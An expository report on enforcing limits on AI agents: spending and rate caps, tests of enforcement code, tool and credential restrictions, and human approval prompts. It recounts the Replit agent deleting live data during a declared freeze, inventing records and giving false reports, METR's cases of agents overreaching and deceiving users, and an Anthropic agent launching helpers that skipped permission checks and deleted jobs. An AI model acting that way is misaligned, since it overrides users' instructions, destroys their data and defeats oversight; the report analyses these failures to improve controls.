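The repaired checkers accepted none of 209 damaged files. By the usual statistics, this suggests a false-accept rate (the share of defective work that a checker accepts) of at most 1.8%. However, the authors had used the same kinds of damage to find the checkers' faults, so the result mainly shows that they had repaired the faults those tests could find.

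They therefore stopped changing the checkers and tested them on a new kind of damage. The test software had emptied most of the earlier files or filled them with blanks or filler text. The new files kept their structure but lost their content, like a contract with all its headings and no text under them. The checkers accepted 14 of the 60 new files, or 23.3%.

The authors first counted 21 of 67 as defective, but after reviewing all 21 they decided that seven were not. In one of the seven, the task was to remove fixed delays from some code, and emptying the code had removed them. Judging their own failures this way can introduce bias, but the authors released their decisions for others to inspect.

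Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The authors had earlier fixed a checker that accepted headings with no text below them, but nobody fixed three other checkers with the same fault. One of those three accepted a data-processing agreement in which every clause was blank.

Both the earlier figure of zero and the 23.3% depend on the kinds of damage the testers chose, so neither is the checkers' true error rate. The 1.8% bound applied only to more damage of the earlier kinds. A low false-accept rate is useful only if the reader knows who produced the bad examples and whether the developers had already used them for repairs.

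### One codebase, examined by its owners

Bhardwaj and colleagues examined only their own codebase. They wrote the programs, the checkers and the software that did most of the damage, and Varun Bhardwaj founded Qualixar, the company that develops the harness. Their willingness to report embarrassing mistakes makes the individual defects believable, but it doesn't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The AI audit provided a partly external check, but the authors decided which findings to accept.

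That audit also had an enforcement gap. The authors had asked two agents to review the code without changing it, but one edited three source files while the other was reading the same code. The authors now recommend giving each auditor a separate copy.

Some signs suggest that the problem is not limited to this harness. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) audited their own harness for small AI models and found four defects that its 625 tests had missed. For example, the software dropped one section of its configuration and counted one budget in two different units. In every case, a test had checked a property close to the one that was broken. This was also a self-audit, but by a different team on different software.

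The documentation for AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, describes a condition that stops a team of agents after a set number of seconds. Microsoft also notes that group chats check such conditions after each agent responds, so a slow response could run past the timeout unless something else interrupts it. This is an inference from the documentation, not a measured failure, but a developer who read only the description of the timeout could easily expect a hard cap.

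### The deletion test

According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the only question that would have revealed the time-limit defect is "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" To apply this *deletion test*, an engineer removes the code that enforces a limit and runs the existing tests. If one fails, somebody will probably notice if the enforcement ever disappears. If they all pass, the limit could stop working unnoticed, and it may not be working now.

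The authors' time limit now passes its tests. Five of the seven runners need outside tools to run, so one test inspects the source code of all seven and fails if any lacks the cut-off. Another test runs a program with a 2-second limit. Without the cut-off, that run lasts 60.1 seconds. The authors also undid twelve repairs from one release, one at a time, and tests caught eleven of the reversals. The other repair had changed the code in two places, and no test covered the second.

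Software engineers have long used a similar method called *extreme mutation testing*, in which a tool empties a whole function and checks whether any test fails. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of functions that could be emptied without any test failing was 10.1%. That figure covers functions of every kind, so the share for enforcement code could be higher or lower. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) links the problem to weak pass criteria, where tests run the code but don't properly check what it did.

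A limit can pass the deletion test and still be defective. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for extreme mutation testing, cautions that functions that pass can still have testing problems. For example, the authors' proof required the reserve in the time-limit formula to be less than half the time limit, but the code allowed exactly half. Their test expected a 30-second reserve for a 60-second limit because they had written it from the code, not the rule. Deleting the code would have made this test fail, so the wrong limit would have passed the deletion test.

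The original time limit might also have passed the deletion test. If a test had simulated 61 elapsed seconds and confirmed that no new attempt began, deleting the clock check would have made that test fail, yet a single attempt could still have run for five minutes. The deletion test can show that the tests depend on an enforcement point, but not how much of the activity that point covers or whether the limit is sensible.

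One of the twelve reversals made the program run forever, so its test neither passed nor failed. The paper recommends giving each trial its own deadline and recording a timeout as a separate result. The researchers did the reversals by hand and have not built a tool to automate them. The method also needs a test suite, and a limit that depends on an employee's approval may not have one.

In a related experiment, *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) kept the same model and scenarios but removed the code that blocked rule violations, leaving only the written instructions. Violations then reached the reader, which shows that the code had been stopping violations the model would not have avoided by itself. The experiment doesn't show that anybody would notice if a later update removed the code by accident, so a careful team would want both this experiment and a test that detects the code's removal.

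## Spending and rate caps in agent software

The unenforced time limit in Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness cost nobody any money, because the workload was only a demonstration. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which other agent software ran up costs its users had not intended. The cases came from 21 open-source projects and were reported between 2023 and April 2026.

### The 63 overruns

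Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "token limit", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These are the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

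A second rater then labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels, which were fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and maintainer's statement. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given how common each label was, chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so kappa is about (0.894 − 0.353)/(1 − 0.353), or 0.84, which is high. But this doesn't validate the figure of 63, because Khan reached it through a separate grouping that the second rater did not score. Under the labels, 82 reports count as bugs.

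Khan also sorted all 110 reports by mechanism. Retry loops account for 27, poor visibility of costs for 22, and growth in the text that the agent sends with each request for 13. Another 13 involve storage, 12 a missing budget control, and 11 delegation to other agents. Images that inflate costs account for 6, and settings that the software silently ignores for another 6. The raters agreed much less on these categories (κ = 0.44), partly because many incidents have several causes, so the counts give only a rough ranking.

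The largest documented loss, reported by a single user, is about 2,150 dollars. A user of Claude Code spent 235 dollars in four days when the program got stuck compressing its own conversation history. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a 47,000-dollar bill run up by two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days. That story comes from another publication, so it is weaker evidence than Khan's cases.

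Khan found no case in which anyone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence of how often caps work, since people rarely file bug reports when a cap works.

For similar reasons, Khan claims that overruns recur across independently developed projects, not that they are common. Khan chose the projects partly because they had shown budget problems, so they can't be used to estimate what share of agents overspend. As a partial check, Khan collected 3,461 reports from 20 popular agent projects, chosen without filtering for budget problems, and read 186 of the reports. Of those, 63 from 12 projects qualified (the same number by coincidence).

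This second sample makes it less likely that the keyword search created the pattern. It is weaker evidence than the main catalogue, because Khan coded it alone and had the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 reports. The figure of 12 out of 20 is also not a failure rate, because a project counts as affected even if only one user in a million had a problem. Estimating prevalence would require a count of the runs that went well.

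### How a cap fails

The simplest failure is that no spending cap exists. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all could limit the number of steps and most could limit tokens, the pieces of words that providers bill by, but none had a cost budget. Operators sometimes use a step limit instead, but steps vary widely in price. A limit of twenty steps allows 20 cents of spending at 1 cent per step, but $6 at 30 cents per step. When Khan tested step limits against a cap of about half a cent, spending exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395%.

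A harness that tracks spending can usually calculate the cost of a call only after the reply arrives. If it checks the total between calls, it will allow the call that exceeds the cap, so the final bill can reach the cap plus the cost of one more call. This hardly matters when calls cost 5 cents and the cap is 50 dollars, but it matters a lot when one call is huge. Khan's catalogue includes a single call of up to 2 million tokens, made by a component meant only to keep track of what the agent had done. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

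Retries can lead to overspending when a limit applies to each attempt and nobody tracks the total. If a harness allows 5 cents per attempt and retries a failing task every 10 seconds for eight hours, it can spend up to $144 over 2,880 attempts without breaking the limit. The harness may also fail to count retries made by lower-level software. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's client library retries some requests automatically. One user in Khan's catalogue tried to switch off retries after timeouts, but the setting had no effect.

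Reasoning models write out long internal working before they answer, and providers bill for it even when it does not appear in the reply. Khan puts this hidden part at 5 to 50 times the visible output. If the hidden part is ten times as long, a counter that measures only the visible answer covers one-eleventh of the output. By the formula for partial coverage given earlier, a $1 cap would then stop the agent at about $11, ignoring the cost of input.

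A harness can avoid this by using the token count that the provider returns with each reply, as long as the count is complete. Khan cites four bug reports from one framework, Pydantic AI, in which the count was missing or wrong. In Khan's simulation, when the provider reported only half of true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Checking the real bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%.

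### Two agents and one dollar

Parallel agents can overspend even when the harness knows every price exactly. Suppose 1 dollar remains in a shared budget and two agents each want to make a 90-cent call:

1. The harness checks the balance for agent A, finds 1 dollar and sends A's call.
2. Before A's call returns, the harness checks the balance for agent B. It still shows 1 dollar, because the harness records spending only when a call finishes. The harness sends B's call too.
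3. Both calls finish. The agents have spent 1.80 dollars, and the budget is 80 cents overdrawn.

Both checks were correct when they ran. With ten agents, the same error would allow $9 of spending against a $1 balance.

The solution is to check the balance and deduct the money in a single operation, using a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. While A holds the lock, the harness deducts 90 cents. When B's turn comes, the harness finds only 10 cents left and refuses the call. Locking only the check would not help, because the balance would still be 1 dollar when B's turn came.

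Khan tested this with three parallel agents sharing a budget of 0.06 cents. Each made a call costing 0.023 cents, for a total of 0.069 cents. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an unlocked counter and in none with a properly locked one. Khan had turned the model's randomness off, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration repeated 30 times than to 30 independent tests. They show that the error is real but don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

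Khan also varied the budget. The unlocked counter overshot only when three calls cost more than the whole budget, so the same faulty code was harmless with a budget of 0.1 cents. This fault is what Reason calls a latent condition. A team could run the code for months and discover the error only when the balance ran low, which is when the cap is needed.

### What the remedies cost

The locked counter in this experiment used *reservation*. Before each call, the harness estimates the highest price the call could reach. If the balance can't cover that amount, the harness refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the amount, sends the call, and afterwards refunds whatever the call did not use. Reservation works even when prices arrive late or agents run in parallel, as long as the estimate is high enough.

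Reserving money before each call makes the harness refuse some work that the budget could have covered. Khan's locked counter reserved 0.031 cents per call, so only one of the three agents could start, although two calls would have cost 0.046 cents in total and fitted within the budget. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved a mean of 6.2 times and a median of 2.5 times the actual cost of a call. In a trial with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap, the harness completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the true price but adds roughly 1 to 1.7 seconds per call, or 5 to 9 minutes over 300 calls.

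Programmers also have to remember to use a lock. Khan wrote a budget library in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject code that reuses a value after passing it to another part of the program. With this library, code that omits the lock does not compile, which is an advantage when several agents share a budget. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter performed equally well. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, so most developers would have to rewrite their software to benefit.

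Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts take a different approach and divide the money in advance. Each agent gets a contract that sets its budget, its time limit and the tools it may use. An agent that delegates work can issue contracts to others, but their budgets may not add up to more than its own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

With a total budget of 10 dollars and a 10% reserve, three agents would get 3 dollars each. No agent draws on another's balance, so the two-agent error cannot occur. However, one agent can run out while another still has money left. Ye and Tan reduce this problem by returning unspent money to a common pool when an agent finishes.

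The contracts do not solve the problem of prices arriving late, because the monitor still checks between actions. Ye and Tan report zero violations of the budget-splitting rule in 50 trials, even though one of those trials included the agent that used 56,000 tokens. The rule applies to the total, so an agent can exceed its own share without breaking it.

On 70 coding problems, agents under contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used without contracts. The cap itself probably caused little of the drop, because agents under contract used on average only 7% of their 50,000-token budget. They also had three rounds to solve each problem instead of six, and prompts told them how much budget was left. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without contracts, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

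Caps on the provider's servers need no code from the customer, and an agent cannot get around them while it uses that account. Khan considers them stronger than anything in the customer's own software. But they are coarse. When a project reaches its monthly cap, all its agents stop, even if only one of them was wasting money. The cap also doesn't cover spending at a second provider. Khan sensibly recommends using both kinds, with the provider's cap as the outer limit. An organisation could set that cap at the most it can afford to lose in a month and use the harness to limit each task to what it should cost.

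### Alerts and hard caps at the providers

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer caps that stop requests. OpenAI and Google also offer controls that only send messages, and customers can easily confuse the two.

| Control | At the limit | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification; requests continue | Stops nothing |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail | Customer must switch it on; small overrun possible |
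| Anthropic monthly cap for each customer tier | Requests fail until next month | No cap for customers with custom terms |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail | Limit on the default workspace can miss some usage |
| Google AI Studio project cap | Requests fail | Delay of about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Sends emails; requests continue | Stops nothing by itself |
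| Google Cloud spend cap | New requests fail | Covers one service in one project |

Anthropic lets customers divide their account into workspaces and set a limit on each one. But it warns that a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage there, such as sessions of its hosted agents and some use of Claude Code. The organisation-wide limit covers all of this usage, so it is safer to rely on.

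In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced Google's AI Studio spend caps in March and told customers they must pay for any overrun during the enforcement delay of about ten minutes. A group of agents spending 20 dollars a minute would go about 200 dollars over. If somebody lifts the separate Google Cloud spend cap to restore service, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An engineer who lifts it on the 3rd to fix an outage could leave the project without a cap for four weeks.

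OpenAI's limits have changed the most. When the company introduced project budgets in 2024, it promised on its settings page that once a project exceeded its monthly amount, "subsequent API requests will be rejected", as Willison noted at the time in *OpenAI*. (The API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model.) Customers later found that the budgets had become alerts. *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, opened with a complaint that the company had changed the organisation-wide budget without telling anyone.

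In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported setting a 1-dollar budget on a spare project and continuing to make calls. OpenAI sent a warning email, but the calls still worked. According to the user, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits were now only notifications and that the documentation was wrong. *Pricing page* found that OpenAI's public price list still included the promise "we'll stop serving your requests".

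These accounts come from customers and differ in some details. In *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, ea016 wrote in October 2025 that the limits had disappeared a few months earlier. One user in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* remembered project limits that stopped requests, usually slightly above the set amount, until OpenAI removed them. Perhaps the change reached customers at different times. But OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) supports their main point, because it lists hard spend limits as a new feature on 22 July 2026.

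In the meantime, people outside the company still believed the old limit applied. In March 2026, PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) praised OpenAI for budgets that halted access. A reader who relied on the article, the price list or a memory of the 2024 settings page would have had no hard cap and no reason to suspect it was missing. The forum user's test cost about a dollar, and any customer who depends on a provider's cap could repeat it.

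Prepaid credit, the obvious substitute while the hard limit was gone, may also be unreliable. *Critical billing bug* (2026), a forum post from April, describes an agent run that started with 5 dollars of credit and left the account 563.88 dollars in debt. This is one unverified complaint, so it shows at most that the failure is possible.

Even a working cap depends on accurate billing data. In August 2025, a fault in Google's billing system charged developers for images they had never generated, and PPC Land reports that one of them faced charges of more than 70,000 dollars. Google acknowledged the error and promised refunds. It did not yet offer project caps, which PPC Land argues would have limited the damage. Caps probably would have kept the bills down, but they would also have shut off working applications because of spending that never happened.

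### Rate caps

A rate cap limits how fast an agent uses a service, not how much it uses in total. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and its servers reject requests that exceed any of them. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request per second. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* distinguishes rate limits, which constrain usage, from spend alerts, which do not stop requests.

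Rate caps are hard caps, but they control spending poorly. The lowest output limit Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5.5 is 400,000 tokens a minute. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, an agent could stay within that limit and still spend 4 dollars a minute, or 5,760 dollars a day. It would reach Anthropic's lowest monthly spending cap, 500 dollars, in about two hours.

Anthropic also charges for tokens read from its cache, but doesn't count them towards the input rate limit. When an agent sends the same text repeatedly, Anthropic can store it and charge a reduced price for reading it again. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million, because 80% of them come from the cache. The exemption makes sense for managing server capacity, which is one purpose of the limit, but it would mislead anybody who used the limit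 to estimate a bill.

OpenAI's servers return the same error number, 429, for an exceeded rate limit and an exhausted hard spending limit, and Anthropic's do the same for rate limits and monthly tier caps. Waiting a few seconds usually resolves a rate limit error, but a spending cap may block requests until the next month. A harness that treats every 429 as temporary will keep retrying, and if each attempt begins with a paid web search, costs will keep rising even though the model provider has stopped serving requests. Both companies include a more specific code in the error that developers can check to tell the two apart.

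A low rate cap is useful alongside an alert because it gives someone time to respond. Suppose the owner of an overnight agent might take six hours to read an alert email and can accept a loss of $50. The agent must spend no more than about $8.33 an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, and ignoring input, that allows roughly 13,900 output tokens a minute, less than a twentieth of the lowest limit Anthropic publishes for Opus 5.5. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for individual workspaces, but the owner has to calculate and enter the limit.

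## Tool restrictions and the 2025 Replit database deletion

Unlike spending caps, which limit how much an agent does, tool restrictions limit what kinds of action it can take. Replit's website lets people create software by describing it in plain language. In July 2025 its agent deleted a company's live database after the user had ordered a freeze on all changes. The freeze existed only as text in a chat, and the agent could still delete the live data.

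### The freeze and the deletion

Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI system writes it. He enjoyed it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he said he wasn't even mad about $607.70 in extra charges after three and a half days. Soon afterwards he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

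Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze", a temporary ban on changes to the system. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent had explicit directives to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin later found that records were missing. When he asked, the agent replied that it had deleted live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July.

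SaaStr explains in its own account how this was possible. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent could change it directly while working on the app. Lemkin's team had not realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." ("Development" is the version that programmers are still working on.)

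The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all. He resumed using the agent and tried another freeze on 20 July. He posted that Replit offered no way to enforce one, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

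### Disputed details

The deletion is well established, but its cause is unclear. The agent wrote that it "panicked" after database queries came back empty. A language model asked to explain its past behaviour produces a plausible explanation, which may not be true. This agent was also wrong about the rollback, so its confession is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's logs would be much better evidence. CPO Magazine reports that Masad promised a postmortem (a written investigation) and a refund.

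Accounts also differ on what prompted Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr links them to code changes during the freeze, while The Register links them to a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Neither says that Lemkin forbade the deletion itself eleven times.

The "significant data loss" recorded in the AI Incident Database was probably temporary, since SaaStr calls the recovery successful. Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

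SaaStr accuses the agent of lying about the rollback, but a simpler explanation is that it may have been mistaken because it lacked the documentation. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covers database changes, but Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The invented records and false reports are harder to explain by missing documentation.

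### Why the freeze stopped nothing

Fortune describes the freeze as a "protective measure", which makes it sound like a feature of the product. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce one. The freeze was only an instruction, whereas a permission is a right that software grants or withholds when a request arrives. The public accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

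1. Lemkin typed the freeze, and the harness included it in the text that the model reads.
2. The model later wrote a request to run a destructive database command.
3. The harness ran the command with a login that had access to the live data.
4. The database checked whether that login had the right to delete records. It did, so the database deleted them.

No software checked the command against the freeze. Capital letters may have changed what the model wrote in step 2, but they could not affect steps 3 and 4.

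Even a model that rarely breaks instructions is risky over a long project. If it breaks an instruction in 1 of every 1,000 actions, and each action is independent, the chance of at least one violation over 2,000 actions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. That risk may be acceptable when the user can undo the mistake, but not when the mistake could be deleting the only copy of a customer list.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that "the model is not a security boundary" and that every control should hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent. The argument also applies to Lemkin's case, which involved no attacker, because Podala Narasimha counts ordinary model error as a threat, and a destructive command that the database accepts deletes the same records whether an attack or an error caused it.

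### The same ban in four places

Lemkin's ban on changing live data could have gone in any of four places.

| Place | When the agent tries to delete live records | What the ban can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The deletion goes ahead unless the model complies | Any lapse by the model |
| Harness's list of allowed tools | The agent has no deletion tool | Deletions through a more general tool |
| Agent's credentials | The agent has no login that can change live data | Other logins within the agent's reach |
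| Database | The database rejects the command | Conditions the database knows nothing about, such as a freeze |

A list of allowed tools works well for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions about opening hours. It is much weaker for a coding agent, which usually needs to run shell commands. The harness could also silently fail to enforce the list, as happened with some of the settings in Khan's catalogue. An owner can test for this on a system that holds nothing valuable by asking the agent to use a tool that isn't on the list.

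The best way to enforce Lemkin's ban would have been through the agent's credentials. If the agent's only login had been for a test copy of the database, nothing it deleted would have affected the live records. The disadvantage is that such an agent can't repair live data either. Somebody has to do that by hand, or temporarily give the agent a login with more access and remember to revoke it.

Rules on the server that holds the data or runs the software can be more precise. In Podala Narasimha's example, ordinary Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but they cannot stop an agent with that permission from setting the number to zero, which would shut the program down. An extra rule on the Kubernetes server can block that specific change, even if the agent bypasses the harness with a stolen credential. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements,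 so the argument for this design is based on how the parts work, not on a record of incidents prevented.

The prompt is still useful for restrictions that software can't easily check, such as "don't make the welcome page sound pushy". A page that breaks that rule is also easy to fix.

### Replit's repair

Masad responded publicly on 20 July. The next day, Replit announced separate development and production databases, at first as a trial for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). Replit had probably started this work before the deletion, since Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the company was promising improvements soon.

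Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. In the agent's sessions, the standard database address leads to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Replit enforces the ban through credentials and the database rather than the prompt. Under this arrangement, the command that deleted Lemkin's records would have deleted test data.

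The agent can still affect the production database indirectly. If it removes a table from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the production database when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning. Replit also drops the data in a renamed table or column unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

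The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages, but some apps use a different database, and the documentation explains how to check which one an app uses. Copies of some older apps kept the original app's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's records were deleted.

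None of this enforces the freeze Lemkin declared, which covered code as well as data. Masad promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted it would enforce a freeze. A mode without editing tools should stop the agent from making changes while the user stays in it. But a user who types "freeze" in the ordinary mode is still only giving the model an instruction.

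Replit also improved recovery. It gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which should make false claims about rollback less likely (Replit, 2025). Users can now restore a production database to an earlier point. Replit keeps only 7 days of history on its Core plan and 28 on its Pro and Teams plans, so recovering from a deletion discovered after that requires another backup.

Two later cases involving other coding agents show how much recovery matters. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code, while moving a site to a new server, deleted the live systems and backups of Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online learning community. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that another company lost reservations and customer records. The OECD's monitor compiles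 its entries automatically from news reports, so the details need some caution. But in both cases the agent could delete the backups as well as the originals, and a backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent lacks permission to delete it.

### When a permitted tool makes an unauthorised call

Separate databases solve Lemkin's problem by keeping the agent away from live data. But many agents are useful only because they can change live systems, so their owners have to control individual tool calls.

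If a shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds, the agent could refund 20 dollars to a customer whose parcel never arrived or 2,000 dollars to someone who bought nothing. Both calls use the same tool and the same valid login, so permission to use the tool allows both.

Surapani and colleagues therefore separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that request is allowed. They argue that software should authorise each tool call separately, based on who delegated the task, what the agent is about to do, which object it will affect and the conditions at that moment.

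A common safeguard is to give an agent no more authority than the person it works for. Podala Narasimha recommends that a server allow only actions that both the user and the agent have the right to take. This prevents an employee from using an agent with broader access to read files that the employee isn't allowed to open. It would not have helped Lemkin, who had the right to delete his own database but hadn't agreed to this deletion. To block it, the system would have needed a record of his consent outside the model. For example, a freeze switch could make the agent's database login read-only until Lemkin turned it off.

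Surapani and colleagues also want the check to consider whether the content that prompted an action had the authority to prompt it. If the agent's account is right, it deleted the records in response to empty query results, not a request from Lemkin. An empty result is only data, as is a customer's email containing the words "refund me 2,000 dollars", so neither has that authority. This is probably the hardest part of the check to build, because a model combines everything it has read when choosing its next step.

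Checks on single calls can also miss their combined effect. An agent allowed to delete up to ten records per call can delete all 1,206 executive records in 121 permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues call limits on this accumulation "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems. A daily limit on deletions would help here, but somebody has to choose the number, and a legitimate clean-up may need to exceed it.

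### METR's incident list and an agent nobody logged

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found 18 of them in its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other 2 anonymously. The list does not include Lemkin's case.

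METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases if companies applied it.

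The list can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach, because METR chose its own 18 cases for being interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and relied mostly on what companies had published for the rest. Selection also weakens the conclusion about monitoring, because METR included public cases only if the source described them in enough detail, and an incident that left no log is much less likely to qualify.

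*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report, describes an incident of this kind at Anthropic from section 5.2.5 of that report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with a setting that skips permission checks. One helper then deleted a large number of jobs that were running or waiting to run on the cluster.

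Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion. The company believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted other people's by mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. A log could have shown whether the helper misidentified the jobs or knowingly deleted other people's, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

An instruction failed to restrict an agent at Replit, while one at Anthropic removed a restriction because the software let the agent that started a helper decide whether the helper would face permission checks. Surapani and colleagues note that in a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as one agent passes it to another. Under that rule, the harness would have blocked any helper with fewer checks than its parent, regardless of the old instructions.

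The old instructions were what Reason calls a latent condition. They may have been harmless when written, perhaps for a less sensitive system, and the blogger blames the incident on a failure to revisit them. A review of the cluster's access rules alone could have missed the instructions because they were in the agent's input.

Anthropic has since added controls that it judges would very likely have blocked the helpers from skipping permission checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring of records still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

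## Human approval of agent actions

A common control requires a person to approve each risky action, as Replit's approval step does for database changes. Even if every such action waits for approval, the control stops very little when people approve actions without reading them.

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constant clicking can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

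These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading, because an attentive reviewer will approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are harmless. The share of harmful commands that people refuse is a more useful measure, and Anthropic tested it with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

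The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was about to make an automated replacement for human approval the default. Still, real users who were three times as attentive would miss most of the dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could be due to fatigue, or to differences between testers, since each saw only one planted command and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

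Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Others write a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that a sizable minority of users inside their own company did this.

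Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

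### A reviewer's day

Suppose a developer gets 200 approval prompts a day, spends 10 seconds on each, and one action in 2,000 is harmful. Reviewing the prompts takes about 33 minutes a day. The developer sees a harmful action once every ten working days on average, after about five and a half hours of review. About 90% of days have no harmful actions, and the chance of going ten working days in a row without one is 37%.

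A developer who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 99.95% of the time and saves most of the 33 minutes. As in Rasmussen's model, the developer notices the saved time immediately but doesn't see the added risk. Each harmless approval makes the next one seem safer, just as each safe return of the shuttle made the next flight seem safer to its engineers.

Over 250 working days, the developer sees 50,000 prompts, of which 25 are harmful. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the developer would refuse three or four of those and approve the rest.

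The rate of one in 2,000 is an assumption. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7, or about one in 100. At that rate, the developer would have a reason to refuse about twice a day. But a refused action isn't necessarily harmful, so the rate of serious harm is probably lower.

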